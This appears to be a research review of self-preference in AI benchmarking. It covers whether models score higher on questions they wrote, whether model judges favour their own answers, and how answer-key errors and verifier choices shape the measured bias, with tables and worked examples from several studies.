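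Claude is missing from both tables, although it wrote some of the questions in the marking check. With only two models in each table, a bias in one could hide an opposite bias in the other.

Hasegawa and colleagues contrast their result with that of Panickssery and colleagues, who found self-preference in the marking of news summaries. They argue that marking an answer against a key is more objective than rating a summary and leaves less room for bias. A judge deciding whether "add the cinnamon" matches the reference answer does have less freedom than one choosing the better summary. But Gemini gave a different mark from the human on about a third of the answers, so the key left considerable room for judgement. The explanation would be more convincing if the same judges had also rated the answers without a key and favoured their own.

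### The repetition with toys

*ProMQA-Assembly* (Hasegawa, Imrattanatrai and colleagues, 2025) repeated both checks on a new dataset about assembling take-apart toys, this time including Claude and reporting the cell sizes. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash each wrote questions. One person checked them, and 20 from each model went into the test. The same person marked the answers.

| Predictor | GPT-4o's questions | Claude's questions | Gemini's questions |
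|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 47.5 | 42.5 | 47.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.0 | 27.5 | 37.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27.5 | 30.0 | 37.5 |

The diagonal cells average 37.5 and the other cells 36.7, a difference of 0.8 points. Each cell has 20 questions, so half a mark on one question changes the cell's score by 2.5 points, and the interval around the difference could extend up to 15 points either way.

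The researchers argued from the rankings. GPT-4o did best on its own questions, but it also did best on the other models' questions. They did not treat Gemini's high score on its own questions as favouritism, because the other models also found those questions easy. This reasoning is sound, but it ignores the size of the differences. Claude scored 2.5 points higher on Gemini's questions than on GPT-4o's, while Gemini scored ten points higher. If Claude's 2.5 points measure how much easier Gemini's questions were, Gemini had a 7.5-point advantage on its own questions. The rankings don't show this advantage, but it is only three half marks, so it is weak evidence of favouritism.

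For GPT-4o and Gemini alone, the double difference is now +10.0, compared with −14.9 in ProMQA. This isn't a strict replication, because the Gemini model and the task are both different. The reversal doesn't need an explanation in any case, because an interval for the new figure, calculated in the same way as the widest one for ProMQA, extends about 42 points either way.

In the marking check, all three models marked the 180 answers from the first check, 60 of which came from each model. Their marks could be compared with the person's.

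| Predictor | GPT-4o marks | Claude marks | Gemini marks | Person marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.2 | 40.0 | 50.8 | 45.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 33.3 | 30.8 | 39.2 | 33.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 30.8 | 30.8 | 36.7 | 31.7 |

Gemini scored itself five points higher than the person did, but it also scored GPT-4o five points higher and Claude almost six. GPT-4o and Claude each scored themselves slightly lower than the person did. The premium is −0.3, and its interval should extend no more than about nine points either way. Of the four checks in the two papers, this one gives the best evidence against a large bias.

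It also weakens the argument about objectivity. The judges had a key here too, yet their marks agreed poorly with the person's. Hasegawa and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two markers rank all the answers the same way and about 0 when their rankings are unrelated. It was between 0.24 and 0.27 for all three judges. The key therefore can't have removed most of the judges' discretion, yet they still did not favour themselves on average. Their disagreements with the person must have come mostly from something other than self-preference, such as general leniency or error.

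One result from the main ProMQA-Assembly benchmark does look like GPT-4o favouring the questions it wrote. It wrote 599 of the 646 questions, and a person wrote the other 47. Without special reasoning prompts or modes, six other multimodal models scored between four and 18 points higher on the person's questions, while GPT-4o scored 4.5 points lower on them (43.6 against 48.1 on its own). But when the researchers asked GPT-4o to reason step by step, it scored higher on the person's questions, like the other models (54.3 against 45.2 on its own). This prompt raised its score on the 47 questions by almost 11 points, more than twice the gap that had suggested favouritism.

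## Do models score better on questions they wrote themselves?

Models often score better on tests they wrote themselves, and the largest known cause is errors in the answer key. *SILENCER* tested seven models, which beat their expected scores by about 10% of the average score on their own mathematics tests and about 6% on their own language tests. Most of this advantage came from mistakes that a model made when writing the key and repeated when answering the questions. The topics and wording mattered much less. Experiments where people checked the key, or where there was no key, give mixed results, and none is strong enough to show how much advantage remains once the key is right.

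### Comparing a model's own test with a human one

*SILENCER*, published by Yuan and colleagues at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS 2025, tested seven models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Qwen-Plus, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-32B. Each model wrote a mathematics test and a language-understanding test, with answer keys, using BenchMaker, a procedure in which a model writes questions on a varied list of topics and corrects its own answers as it goes. All seven then took every test, as well as two written by people, MATH for mathematics and MMLU-Pro for language understanding.

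To allow for differences in difficulty, Yuan and colleagues divided each score by the average score of a group of reference models on the same test:

relative score = model's accuracy ÷ reference models' average accuracy

self-bias = relative score on the model's own test − relative score on the human test

Suppose a model gets 84% on its own test, where the reference models average 70%, and 66% on the human test, where they average 60%. Its relative scores are 1.2 and 1.1, so its self-bias is 0.1.

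The seven models were also the reference group in this part of the study. Their average self-bias was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. On a test where the reference models average 70%, a self-bias of 0.103 corresponds to about seven percentage points. The paper gives no confidence intervals for these averages, which come from only seven models.

### Topic, wording and answer key

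A model might do well on its own test because it chose topics it knows, finds its own wording easy to follow, or put its own mistakes into the answer key. Yuan and colleagues isolated each cause by letting the model supply only one part of the test. They then measured how much higher its relative score was than on the human test.

| What the experiment measures | Questions | Wording | Answer key | Mathematics | Language |
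|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total self-bias | Model's | Model's | Model's | 0.1032 | 0.0575 |
| Effect of wording | Human | Model's | Human | 0.0205 | 0.0061 |
| Effect of topic | Model's | o3-mini's | o3-mini's | 0.0247 | 0.0077 |
| Effect of the key | Human | Human | Model's | 0.0921 | 0.0545 |

To measure the effect of wording, the researchers had each model paraphrase the human questions and kept the human answer key. To measure the effect of topic, they kept the model's questions but used OpenAI's o3-mini, as a stand-in for human annotators, to replace the wording and the key. To measure the effect of the key, they had each model answer the human questions and used its answers as the key.

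The answer key had about twice the combined effect of topic and wording in mathematics, and about four times their effect in language understanding. A model that writes good questions on neutral topics can therefore still gain a sizeable advantage if nobody checks its answer key.

The three effects add up to more than the measured self-bias, by a third in mathematics (where they sum to 0.137) and by about a fifth in language understanding (0.068). The paper attributes 67% of the bias in mathematics and 80% in language understanding to the key, but these are percentages of the sum of the three effects, not of the measured self-bias.

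The mismatch is likely due in part to overlap between the causes. A model that writes about topics it knows well should make fewer mistakes in the answer key, and so have fewer to repeat when it takes the test. The experiment on the key used human questions, which the model did not choose and may have found harder. BenchMaker also has models correct their answers as they write a test, which may remove some errors from the key. Both differences would make the key's effect look larger when tested alone than it is in a complete test, though probably not by enough to change which cause is largest.

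### How a shared mistake raises a score

Suppose model A writes 100 questions and gets the answer key wrong on ten of them. If A and a competitor, B, each answer 80 of the other 90 correctly, any difference between their scores comes from the ten questions with a wrong key.

| Answers to the ten questions with a wrong key | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Same wrong answer as the key | 8 | 1 |
| True answer | 1 | 7 |
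| Another wrong answer | 1 | 2 |
| Total score with A's key | 88 | 81 |
| Total score with a correct key | 81 | 87 |

B scores six points higher than A with a correct key. With A's key, A scores seven points higher than B, because A earns marks for its own mistakes and B loses marks for correct answers. If these two models are the reference group, A's relative score rises from 0.96 to 1.04, so ten wrong answers in a key of 100 are enough to produce an effect of almost 0.08.

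The answer keys for the mathematics tests contained wrong answers at about this rate. On average, o3-mini marked 87.7% of the answers in the keys as right, ranging from 81.9% for Qwen-Plus to 92.7% for QwQ-32B. All seven models date from 2024 or early 2025. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes in the keys for tests of the same difficulty, so the effect may now be smaller on easy tests. It could return on tests hard enough to challenge the model writing them.

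Yuan and colleagues also prove that models must, on average, agree with their own keys at least as often as with a key from a randomly chosen member of the group. The proof treats writing the key and answering the question as two independent attempts. If model A answers "Sydney" 80% of the time and "Canberra" 20% when asked for the capital of Australia, and model B does the reverse, then A's answer matches A's key with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, but B's key with probability 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. The advantage disappears only if all the models give each answer with the same probability.

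An unreliable model can do worse with its own answer key than with a reliable model's key, even though models in the group do better with their own keys on average. For example, a model that gives the right answer 60% of the time, and the same wrong answer otherwise, would match a perfect key 60% of the time but its own key only 52% of the time.

The researchers also tried to remove the advantage. Their models pooled their lists of topics, reworded one another's questions, and reconsidered each answer in the key after seeing the other models' answers. In mathematics, these three changes together reduced self-bias only from 0.121 to 0.100. Reconsidering the key reduced it by just 0.010, but the key could still be the main cause, because the changes raised its accuracy only to 89.2% and most of the wrong answers remained. Combining questions from several models reduced self-bias to 0.022, and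 giving more weight to tests whose results agreed with the combined test reduced it to 0.014. Across three subjects and two ways of writing tests, the full method reduced average self-bias from 0.113 to 0.009 and raised the correlation with scores on human tests from 0.655 to 0.833. Much of the reduction in self-bias comes from dilution, because each combined test used questions from three to seven models. A model's own questions made up roughly a fifth of the test, and a fifth of 0.100 is 0.020. A model that contributed no questions would still lack that small advantage.

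### When the human test is the problem

Some models had a negative bias on nearly every generated test, including those that other models wrote. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to contamination, meaning that a model has seen a test's questions during training. Contamination inflates a model's score on the human test, and the formula for self-bias subtracts that score.

They checked this with ConStat, a method that predicts a model's score on the human test from its scores on generated tests and flags models that do much better than predicted. It flagged DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-32B and QwQ-32B in both mathematics and language understanding, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash in language understanding only. This supports contamination less than it appears to, because ConStat measures the same gap that contamination is supposed to explain. The two models flagged in mathematics both reason at length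 before answering, so they might also have a bigger lead on MATH if its problems are harder than the generated ones.

A single model's self-bias mixes favouritism with the gap, whatever caused the gap. In the following invented example, models A, B and C have equal advantages on their own tests, but C has seen the human test. Each cell shows a model's relative score on a generated test minus its relative score on the human test.

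| Predictor | A's test | B's test | C's test | Row average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| C | −0.24 | −0.24 | −0.12 | −0.20 |

A, B and C each do better on their own test than on the other two, although the diagonal alone makes A and B seem to favour themselves strongly and C seem to do the opposite. Subtracting each row's average from its diagonal cell leaves 0.08 for all three models, because contamination shifts every cell in a row equally.

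The column averages in this table are already zero because the models taking the tests are also the reference models, so their relative scores average exactly one on every test. With a different reference group, the column averages might not be zero, and subtracting them would remove anything that raised or lowered all the models' relative scores on a particular test.

By the same arithmetic, contamination of the human test does not change the averages that Yuan and colleagues report. It raises C's relative score on that test by 0.20 and lowers the other two by 0.10 each, so the diagonal still averages 0.08. Likewise, the averages of 0.103 and 0.058 for the seven models do not depend on the human tests. Since each column averages zero, the cells off the diagonal must average −0.017 in mathematics and −0.010 in language understanding. The own-model premium is therefore about 0.120 in mathematics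 and 0.067 in language understanding. This reasoning does not apply to the experiments on remedies, where the researchers drew the reference models from a larger group of 16.

Using ratios can introduce another error, which subtracting averages does not fix. In the earlier example of a ceiling on scores, each model scored 80% on its own test, while the two models averaged 65% on A's test and 87% on B's. Their relative scores were 1.23 and 0.92, which average 1.07, so this measure would give a self-bias of 0.07 where none exists. The error arises when stronger models write harder tests, because a given difference in skill produces a larger ratio on a hard test.

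In *MathDuels*, Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026) had 19 models write 30 mathematics problems each and solve one another's. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the strongest models, wrote the hardest set, which the other models solved 62.9% of the time. But skill at solving problems and skill at writing hard ones were only partly related, so the error may be small in practice. The researchers excluded each model's own problems from its evaluation, so their results cannot show favouritism. They also estimated each model's ability and each problem's difficulty in log-odds, and those estimates could be used to predict how well a model should do on its own problems.

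Repeating *SILENCER*'s comparison in log-odds would show how much of the self-bias comes from using ratios. The answer-key finding is less susceptible to this error because every model wrote a key for the same human-written questions.

### What remains when people check the key

If mistakes in the answer key cause most of the advantage, the advantage should shrink when people correct the key. ProMQA fits this prediction, since neither of its two models showed an advantage on its own questions in a small test. A larger, more recent matrix appears to contradict the prediction.

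Hong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *You Really Didn't Get That?*, tested whether models understand indirect and playful comments on Chinese social media. Eight models each wrote five-choice questions about what a comment meant in its conversation. Human annotators rejected about a quarter of the questions and confirmed the answers to the rest, which all eight models then answered. The last column below gives each model's score on its own questions after removing the row and column averages, as in *Composition, Not Conversation*.

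| Model | Score on its own questions | Its average on other models' questions | Other models' average on its questions | Own score after removing averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.3 | 62.3 | 78.4 | +19.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 89.8 | 59.6 | 87.3 | +8.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 82.3 | 70.8 | 52.5 | +23.7 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 95.9 | 81.3 | 93.0 | −10.7 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 31.8 | 62.7 | 69.7 | −22.0 |
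| MiniMax M2.5 | 88.2 | 65.5 | 67.7 | +19.5 |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 80.8 | 71.9 | 53.2 | +21.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 81.5 | 72.3 | 44.7 | +28.6 |

Models averaged 81.0% on their own questions and 68.3% on other models' questions, a difference of 12.7 percentage points. Six models did better on their own questions than expected from their skill and the questions' difficulty. Qwen did worse than expected on its own questions, but this may be a ceiling effect, since they were so easy that every model scored at least 89% on them.

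The checking could have created some of this advantage. Most of the questions kept after checking had no substantial changes, so the model that wrote them had usually already supplied the right answer. No similar filter selected questions that the other models could answer.

Four models also have exactly the same score, 88.65%, on GPT-5.5's questions. The percentages imply that the number of right answers is a multiple of ten for 44 of the 56 scores on other models' questions, when chance would produce about six. The paper does not explain this pattern, so the matrix is a useful illustration of the method but poor evidence for the size of the effect.

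Kimi's result is the hardest to understand. It answered 32% of its own questions correctly, while every other model answered at least 62% of them. Leaving Kimi out would raise the premium to 19 points. *AutoCode* (2025) reports that models can write solvable programming problems that they cannot solve themselves, but that doesn't explain why Kimi did so much worse on its own questions than seven other models did. Hong and colleagues call the result an exception but don't explain it.

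### Tests without an answer key

A model can have an advantage on questions it wrote even when the answer key doesn't repeat its mistakes. In machine translation, Xu and colleagues found that models did better on source texts they had written, which they attribute to the uniform style of each model's texts.

Staab, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs*, found no comparable effect in a test of social bias. Their benchmark, CAB, compares a model's answers to the same question asked on behalf of different people, such as a male and a female company founder. GPT-5-mini wrote the questions and revised them repeatedly to draw biased answers from a target model. The researchers did this with five target models, removed poor questions by hand, and gave the remaining 400 or so to nine other models.

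Questions tuned to expose bias in one Claude model might exploit weaknesses that other Claude models share. If so, a model would show more bias on questions tuned on a member of its own family than on other questions. Staab and colleagues found no significant difference in how often models gave highly biased answers to the two kinds of question.

This result doesn't contradict *SILENCER*, because CAB's questions have no right answers, so a model cannot gain from repeating a mistake in the answer key. The comparison also doesn't test whether models favour their own questions, because GPT-5-mini wrote all of them and only the target model changed. Only four of the nine tested models were in the same family as a target, and there were fewer than 30 questions per target for each of the three attributes (sex, race and religion). The result suggests that questions tuned on one model are not strongly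 specific to its family, but testing whether GPT-5's answers benefited from being in the same family as GPT-5-mini would require questions written by a second model.

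## What does a fixed verifier control for, and what can it hide?

A fixed verifier applies the same check to every model's questions, so a difference between two sets can't come from one checker being stricter than another. But a generator that makes more mistakes will still have more left after checking. Mistakes the verifier catches no longer affect the scores, so a finding of no favouritism applies only to the questions that remain. The choice of verifier also matters, because models tend to approve their own mistakes.

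### Three jobs with one name

| Job | What it can remove | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Rejecting bad questions | Generator-side advantage on the rejected questions | Advantage from topic and wording in the questions that remain |
| Correcting the answer key | Marks that a generator earns by repeating its own mistakes | Advantage from topic and wording |
| Supplying a neutral mark | Evaluator-side favouritism | All generator-side favouritism, including mistakes in the key |

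This report uses "evaluator" for whatever supplies the mark, but papers often call any checker a verifier. The difference matters because a neutral marker can't correct a wrong answer key, as the Sydney example showed.

Using the same verifier throughout subjects every model's answer key to the same check, but more errors can remain in some keys than in others. Suppose a person catches four in five wrong answers in a key. If model A's key had 20 wrong answers and model B's had five, four of A's errors would remain and one of B's. A can then still gain more marks than B can by repeating the errors left in its own key.

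### Who can do the checking

The fixed verifier is usually a person. In ProMQA, two annotators checked each question independently, and a third settled disagreements and reviewed any answers the first two had added. Hasegawa and colleagues report agreement of 0.87. If that is the share of identical judgements, it is less impressive than it looks, because two people who each approved 80% of the questions at random would agree 68% of the time. The check on generator-side favouritism used a single person, which kept the strictness constant but gave no measure of that person's errors.

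People also reach the limits of their knowledge. *UQ* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 500 unanswered questions from Stack Exchange. For 144 of them, at least one model's answer passed an automatic check, but the researchers could get human verdicts for only 91. Those verdicts were skewed towards wrong answers, because wrong answers are easier to refute than right answers are to confirm.

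A program can mark answers without any preference for style. *SOMA* (Tashkovska, Ouerghemi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models understand body movements in video filmed from the camera wearer's viewpoint. Each model chose one of four options, and a program compared the chosen letter with the answer key. Such a program applies the key even when the key is wrong, and it works only when answers have a fixed form. Proof assistants such as Lean can check a mathematical proof without a key, but someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the question.

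A trained metric can score open-ended answers, and Xu and colleagues used one called MetricX-QE for translations. Such a metric may prefer one model's style. If the preference is equally strong on every text, it cancels in the double difference but still distorts the ranking. If it is stronger on texts that model wrote, it will look like generator-side favouritism.

The remaining option is to use a strong model in place of people. Yuan and colleagues used OpenAI's o3-mini this way to isolate the effect of topic. Two of the seven models they tested, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, also came from OpenAI. If OpenAI's models share mistakes or a style, o3-mini's wording and answer key may have given those two an advantage.

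Some of this bias would cancel, because the study used relative scores, which don't change when an error lowers every score in the same proportion. An advantage for only the OpenAI models would not cancel. If it raised both of their relative scores by 0.05 on every reworded test, the other five models' scores would fall by 0.02 on average, because relative scores average one. Comparing the result with the human test would not remove this shift, because people wrote that test's wording and key. GPT-4o's topic effect would be 0.05 too high, twice the average effect the study found in mathematics.

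The average over all seven models would still be right, because two gains of 0.05 cancel five losses of 0.02. The average would be wrong only if o3-mini helped the OpenAI models more on their own questions than on others'. This could happen if GPT-4o tended to pick topics where it and o3-mini shared misconceptions. Since the study reports the topic effect only as an average, the family connection is a smaller problem than it first appears.

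### Models approve their own mistakes

Nie and colleagues also tested model verifiers on questions with known answers from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test. Five models supplied 500 answers. Going by the published rates, about 13% of them were right. The verifiers did not see the correct answers.

| Verifier | Share of all answers it accepted | Share of accepted answers that were right | Share of right answers it accepted |
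|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, one plain question | 88% | 14% | 97% |
| o3-mini, three stages | 77% | 16% | 94% |
| o3, one plain question | 49% | 21% | 78% |
| o3, three stages | 14% | 31% | 34% |

(The first column of percentages can be calculated from the other two and the 13%.) In the three-stage method, the verifier guesses the question from the answer and compares its guess with the real question, then checks the facts and logic, and finally judges whether the answer is correct. It makes several judgements at each stage, and all must be favourable.

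With simple prompts, Gemini overrated its own answers more than other models' answers, OpenAI's o-series models overrated one another, and Claude overrated every model. The three-stage method with o3 largely removed both the general overrating and the extra overrating of related models. It did so partly by being strict, and it rejected about two-thirds of the right answers. A verifier that accepts only 14% of answers cannot overrate any model by much, so a preference measured in percentage points has to shrink. Repeating the comparison in log-odds would show whether the preference itself had weakened.

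Less reliable verifiers also produced unreliable rankings. Four of the answering models each came first under at least one of six verifiers, and only the three-stage o3 verifier matched the true order. Even this verifier was a poor substitute for people on the unsolved questions. People checked its accepted answers to 91 questions and found a correct answer to only ten. A common fault in these answers was citing references that did not exist.

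These results also cast doubt on o3-mini's judgement that about 88% of the answers in Yuan and colleagues' mathematics keys were right. That figure was not divided by other models' scores, so any leniency in o3-mini's grading would have raised it directly. The questions were much easier than those from Humanity's Last Exam, so o3-mini probably judged them better. But the keys may still have contained more mistakes than it found, and Yuan and colleagues report no comparison with human judgements.

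The clearest evidence that models approve their own mistakes comes from a study of questions about medical images. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six open models answer the questions and then judge unlabelled wrong answers from all six. After adjusting for how lenient each verifier was and how convincing each model's mistakes were, they found that every model's odds of accepting its own mistakes were between 2.3 and 8.5 times its odds of accepting other models' mistakes. A verifier that accepts 60% of other models' mistakes would therefore accept between 78% and 93% of its own. The comparison used only wrong answers, which are the ones a verifier most needs to catch in an answer key.

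Even when models answered the question again without seeing their earlier wrong answer, they gave the same answer, or a compatible one, 79% of the time. Asking a generator to solve its own questions again is therefore a weak check on its answer key.

Jin and colleagues got better results by making the model look for specific evidence. The model first identified a visible detail that would distinguish the proposed answer from a rival. It then examined the image for that detail without seeing either answer, and finally decided which answer the evidence supported. Models using this method accepted 40% of wrong answers on average, compared with about 70% when they simply judged the answer. Their balanced accuracy, which weights right and wrong answers equally, was still only 61%, compared with 50% for guessing.

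Using a competing model as the fixed verifier is much riskier than using it as the fixed evaluator, where its favouritism towards itself usually cancels out in the double difference. If model A checks every answer key, it may pass 90% of its own mistakes but only 60% of model B's. The extra mistakes left in A's key raise A's score on its own questions and lower B's score on them, and the double difference does not remove this effect.

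### How checking can erase or create an advantage

In the earlier example, ten of the 100 answers in A's key were wrong. On those ten questions, A earned eight marks and B one, but with a correct key, A would have earned one and B seven. B answered 80 of the other 90 correctly. If B's own set of questions mirrors A's, then A's lead on its own questions equals the own-model premium.

| What the verifier does with the ten questions | A's lead if it gets 80 of the other 90 right | A's lead if it gets 86 of the other 90 right |
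|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +7 | +13 |
| Removes them | 0 | +6.7 |
| Corrects their key | −6 | 0 |

If A gets 80 of the other 90 right, removing the ten questions erases its advantage. A researcher who tested only the checked questions would correctly find no favouritism in them, but an unchecked test by the same generator would have given A seven extra points. The null result is therefore no evidence about whether that generator is safe to use without a verifier.

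The case where A gets 86 right shows the opposite problem. With a corrected key, A has no advantage on its own questions. Removing the ten questions creates an advantage of 6.7 points, because the remaining questions are all ones that A answered correctly when it wrote the key. This case is plausible, since a model that knew an answer while writing the key is more likely to know it later. The same kind of selection may have affected Hong and colleagues' results. Correcting a wrong key avoids this selection, so it is usually better than removing the question.

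Rejection can also change the mix of question types, as may have happened in ProMQA. In SOMA, a filter designed to catch questions that models can guess without the video removed 62% of the questions about posture but only 31% of those about repeated events. Suppose such a filter leaves posture questions as 30% of A's set and 10% of B's. If A leads B by 20 points on posture and scores the same on everything else, A leads by six points on its own set and by two on B's. The double difference is then four points, even though neither model favours its own questions within any type.

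Equal approval rates do not rule out this problem. The three question writers that Hasegawa and colleagues compared had nearly equal approval rates, but their rejected drafts could still have differed in type.

### When the generator helps filter its own questions

Gemini 2.5 Flash drafted most of the questions in SOMA and was also one of the 37 models tested. To guard against questions that favoured it, Tashkovska and colleagues gave Gemini fixed templates for each type of question and based the answers on people's written descriptions of the videos. This limits how much Gemini's style shapes the questions and keeps many of its mistakes out of the answer key. But the prompt published as an example still let Gemini choose the event to ask about and word the right answer and three wrong ones.

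The other precaution was a filter made of four models: Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-72B and InternVL3-78B. Each tried to answer the questions without seeing the video, and the researchers removed any question that at least two models got right. This removed 1,801 of the 3,928 draft questions, or 46%. People then reviewed the other 2,127, accepting 945, changing 586 and deleting 596.

The filter removes questions whose wording gives away the answer, but it can also put the models used in it at a disadvantage. If four models guessed at random on questions with four options, the filter would remove 26% of the questions. Each of those models would have guessed right on only 14% of the remaining questions, because the filter removed many of the ones it got right. A model outside the filter would still guess right on 25% of them. If Gemini falls back on the same guess when the video doesn't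 help, it is at an 11-point disadvantage on those questions.

Gemini 2.5 Flash is the only one of the four that was also tested. It scored 34.8%, while the other six commercial models averaged 43.8%. On 101 human-written, unfiltered questions about counting repeated movements, it scored 36.6% and the other six averaged 38.3%. A handicap from the filter would produce this pattern, but the evidence is weak. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat Gemini 2.5 Flash by 12 points overall but scored slightly lower on counting, so the counting questions may not separate strong models from weak ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash could also have an advantage from writing the questions that partly offsets a handicap from filtering them. Separating these effects would require questions from another generator and a version of the test whose filter left out Gemini.

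UQ selected its questions in a similar way, although people had written them. GPT-4o attempted each question, and o4-mini estimated how likely the attempt was to be right. UQ kept only questions where that estimate averaged 40% or less. Human reviewers then saw attempts by o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and could treat obvious failures as a sign that a question was hard. The results compare the four models that made attempts with others, such as DeepSeek-R1, that had no part in the selection. This may be slightly unfair to the four, since the process favoured questions they had failed.

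### What to record during checking

Researchers should report how many questions they rejected, corrected and left unchanged for each generator, broken down by question type and reason. Readers can't tell from a total such as "401 of 500 kept" whether the check rejected or corrected more questions from one generator than from another.

Verifiers should not know which model wrote a question, and should see questions from different generators in mixed order. For at least a sample of questions, they should write their own answer before seeing the proposed one, because a plausible wrong answer may influence them. Two verifiers should check some of the same questions, and researchers should report their agreement separately for each generator, because an overall figure could hide poor agreement on one model's questions. If the verifiers are models, they should come from outside the tested families,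 and people should check a sample of both their approvals and their rejections.

The most useful record covers results both before and after checking. Every predictor should answer all the drafts, including those the verifier later rejects. Researchers can then calculate the own-model premium with the original key, again after removing bad questions, and again after correcting the key wherever a question has a right answer. This adds little work when a program does the marking. In ProMQA's check, including the rejected drafts would have meant marking roughly 40% more answers by hand. Those extra marks could have shown whether the human check had removed an advantage for GPT-4o or Gemini.

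## Does a judge favour its own answers, or are they better?

When a judge prefers its own answers, it is mostly because they are better or because it cannot tell that they are worse. A strong model that prefers its own answers to a weak model's is usually right. When it is wrong, it would often have chosen another model's wrong answer as readily. Allowing for these two effects removes most of the apparent self-preference, but some judges still favour themselves. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B, a large open model from 2024, voted for its own wrong answers about 20 percentage points more often than for other models' wrong answers to the same questions.

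A role-swap matrix can show that judges favour themselves on average, but it relies on the judges' own marks. To measure how biased a particular judge is, researchers need outside evidence of how good the answers are, such as a correct solution, another panel's verdict or a human score. Errors in that evidence can look like bias.

### When a program can check the answers

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used tasks where a program or an answer key can show which answer is right. The tasks were 500 mathematics problems (MATH500), 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the general-knowledge test MMLU, and a set of programming exercises (MBPP+). Eleven judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families each compared their own answers with those of the same seven models, which ranged from Llama-3.2-1B to GPT-4o, so no judge could appear to favour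 itself more just because its opponents were weaker. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and contradictory verdicts counted as a tie.

The researchers then kept the comparisons in which exactly one answer was right and calculated two figures:

justified share = own right answers chosen ÷ all own answers chosen

harmful rate = own wrong answers chosen ÷ all own wrong answers

A judge can have a high justified share and a high harmful rate at once. Suppose its own answer is right in 95 of 100 such comparisons, and it chooses that answer in 90 of them. It also chooses its own answer in four of the five comparisons where that answer is wrong. Its justified share is the fraction of its self-choices that are right, which is 90/94, or 96%. Its harmful rate is the fraction of its wrong answers that it still chooses, which is 4/5, or 80%.

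Qwen2.5-72B had similar results in mathematics, with a justified share of 97% and a harmful rate of 86%. Across the 11 judges, the more accurate models chose their own answers more often, with correlations of about 0.8 in all three subjects, and a larger share of those choices was justified. But they also had higher harmful rates in mathematics and general knowledge. The link between accuracy and harmful rate was weaker in programming.

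The 86% is less reliable than it looks. It is an unweighted average over the seven opponents, with 100% against five of them, 53% against GPT-4o and 50% against Mistral-Small. Weak opponents seldom have the right answer when Qwen2.5-72B does not, so some of the 100% figures may be based on only a few cases, yet each counts as much as the figure for GPT-4o.

The published tables also conflict with the formulas. Against Phi-3.5, 100% of Qwen2.5-72B's choices of itself were justified, so it never chose a wrong answer of its own. Yet its harmful rate against the same opponent is also 100%, so the two tables cannot have been calculated from the same verdicts. Perhaps the harmful rate ignores ties and records which answer the judge leaned towards, in which case a judge that guessed would score about 50%.

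A deeper problem is that a harmful rate can include ordinary judging mistakes as well as self-preference. Strong models get easy questions right, so their wrong answers are mostly on hard questions, which they are also likely to judge badly. A judge that believes 17 × 23 is 381 will tend to prefer 381 to the correct 391, and may do so whoever wrote the answer.

### Would the judge have fallen for anyone's mistake?

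*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* adds the missing comparison, which it calls the Evaluator Quality Baseline. The researchers take a question that the judge answered wrongly and a reference model answered correctly, and record the probability that the judge votes for its own wrong answer over the right one. Then they replace the judge's answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and record the probability that the judge votes for that one. If several other models got the question wrong, they average the probabilities for those models' answers.

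excess = average of (probability of voting for own wrong answer − probability of voting for another model's wrong answer)

Here is an invented example with four questions.

| Question | Vote for own wrong answer | Vote for another model's wrong answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 80% | +10 |
| 2 | 60% | 65% | −5 |
| 3 | 40% | 30% | +10 |
| 4 | 10% | 5% | +5 |
| Average | 50% | 45% | +5 |

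The judge backs its own wrong answers 50% of the time and other models' wrong answers 45% of the time. Only the five-point difference depends on who wrote the answer, and the other 45 points reflect poor judging, so the harmful rate alone would overstate the bias.

The researchers applied this test to earlier studies, including the tasks and judges that Chen, Wei and colleagues used. The table shows five of the 11 judges and the average of all 11.

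| Judge | MATH500: vote for own wrong answer | MATH500: excess | MMLU: vote for own wrong answer | MMLU: excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 54.1% | +20.0 | 62.0% | +19.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 49.1% | +12.4 | 67.6% | +17.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 21.4% | −3.8 | 65.4% | +23.3 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 42.7% | +1.4 | 43.2% | +0.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 30.6% | −5.1 | 18.7% | −12.6 |
| Average of 11 judges | 39.4% | +2.0 | 49.1% | +6.9 |

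In mathematics the effect nearly vanished. The excess was zero or negative for seven of the 11 judges (five according to the paper's text, but seven in its table), and only the two largest Qwen models had a statistically significant excess. On MMLU most of the raw figure also disappeared, but seven judges kept a significant excess, including all five Qwen models. Across all the studies the researchers repeated, the baseline accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the results lost statistical significance.

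The largest effects come from the fewest cases, because strong models make few mistakes. Qwen2.5-72B's figure for mathematics is based on 20 wrong answers, and its p-value implies an interval of roughly 10 to 30 points. Llama-3.3-70B gave 50 wrong answers, and its excess in mathematics ranged from −32 points against one reference model to +16 against another.

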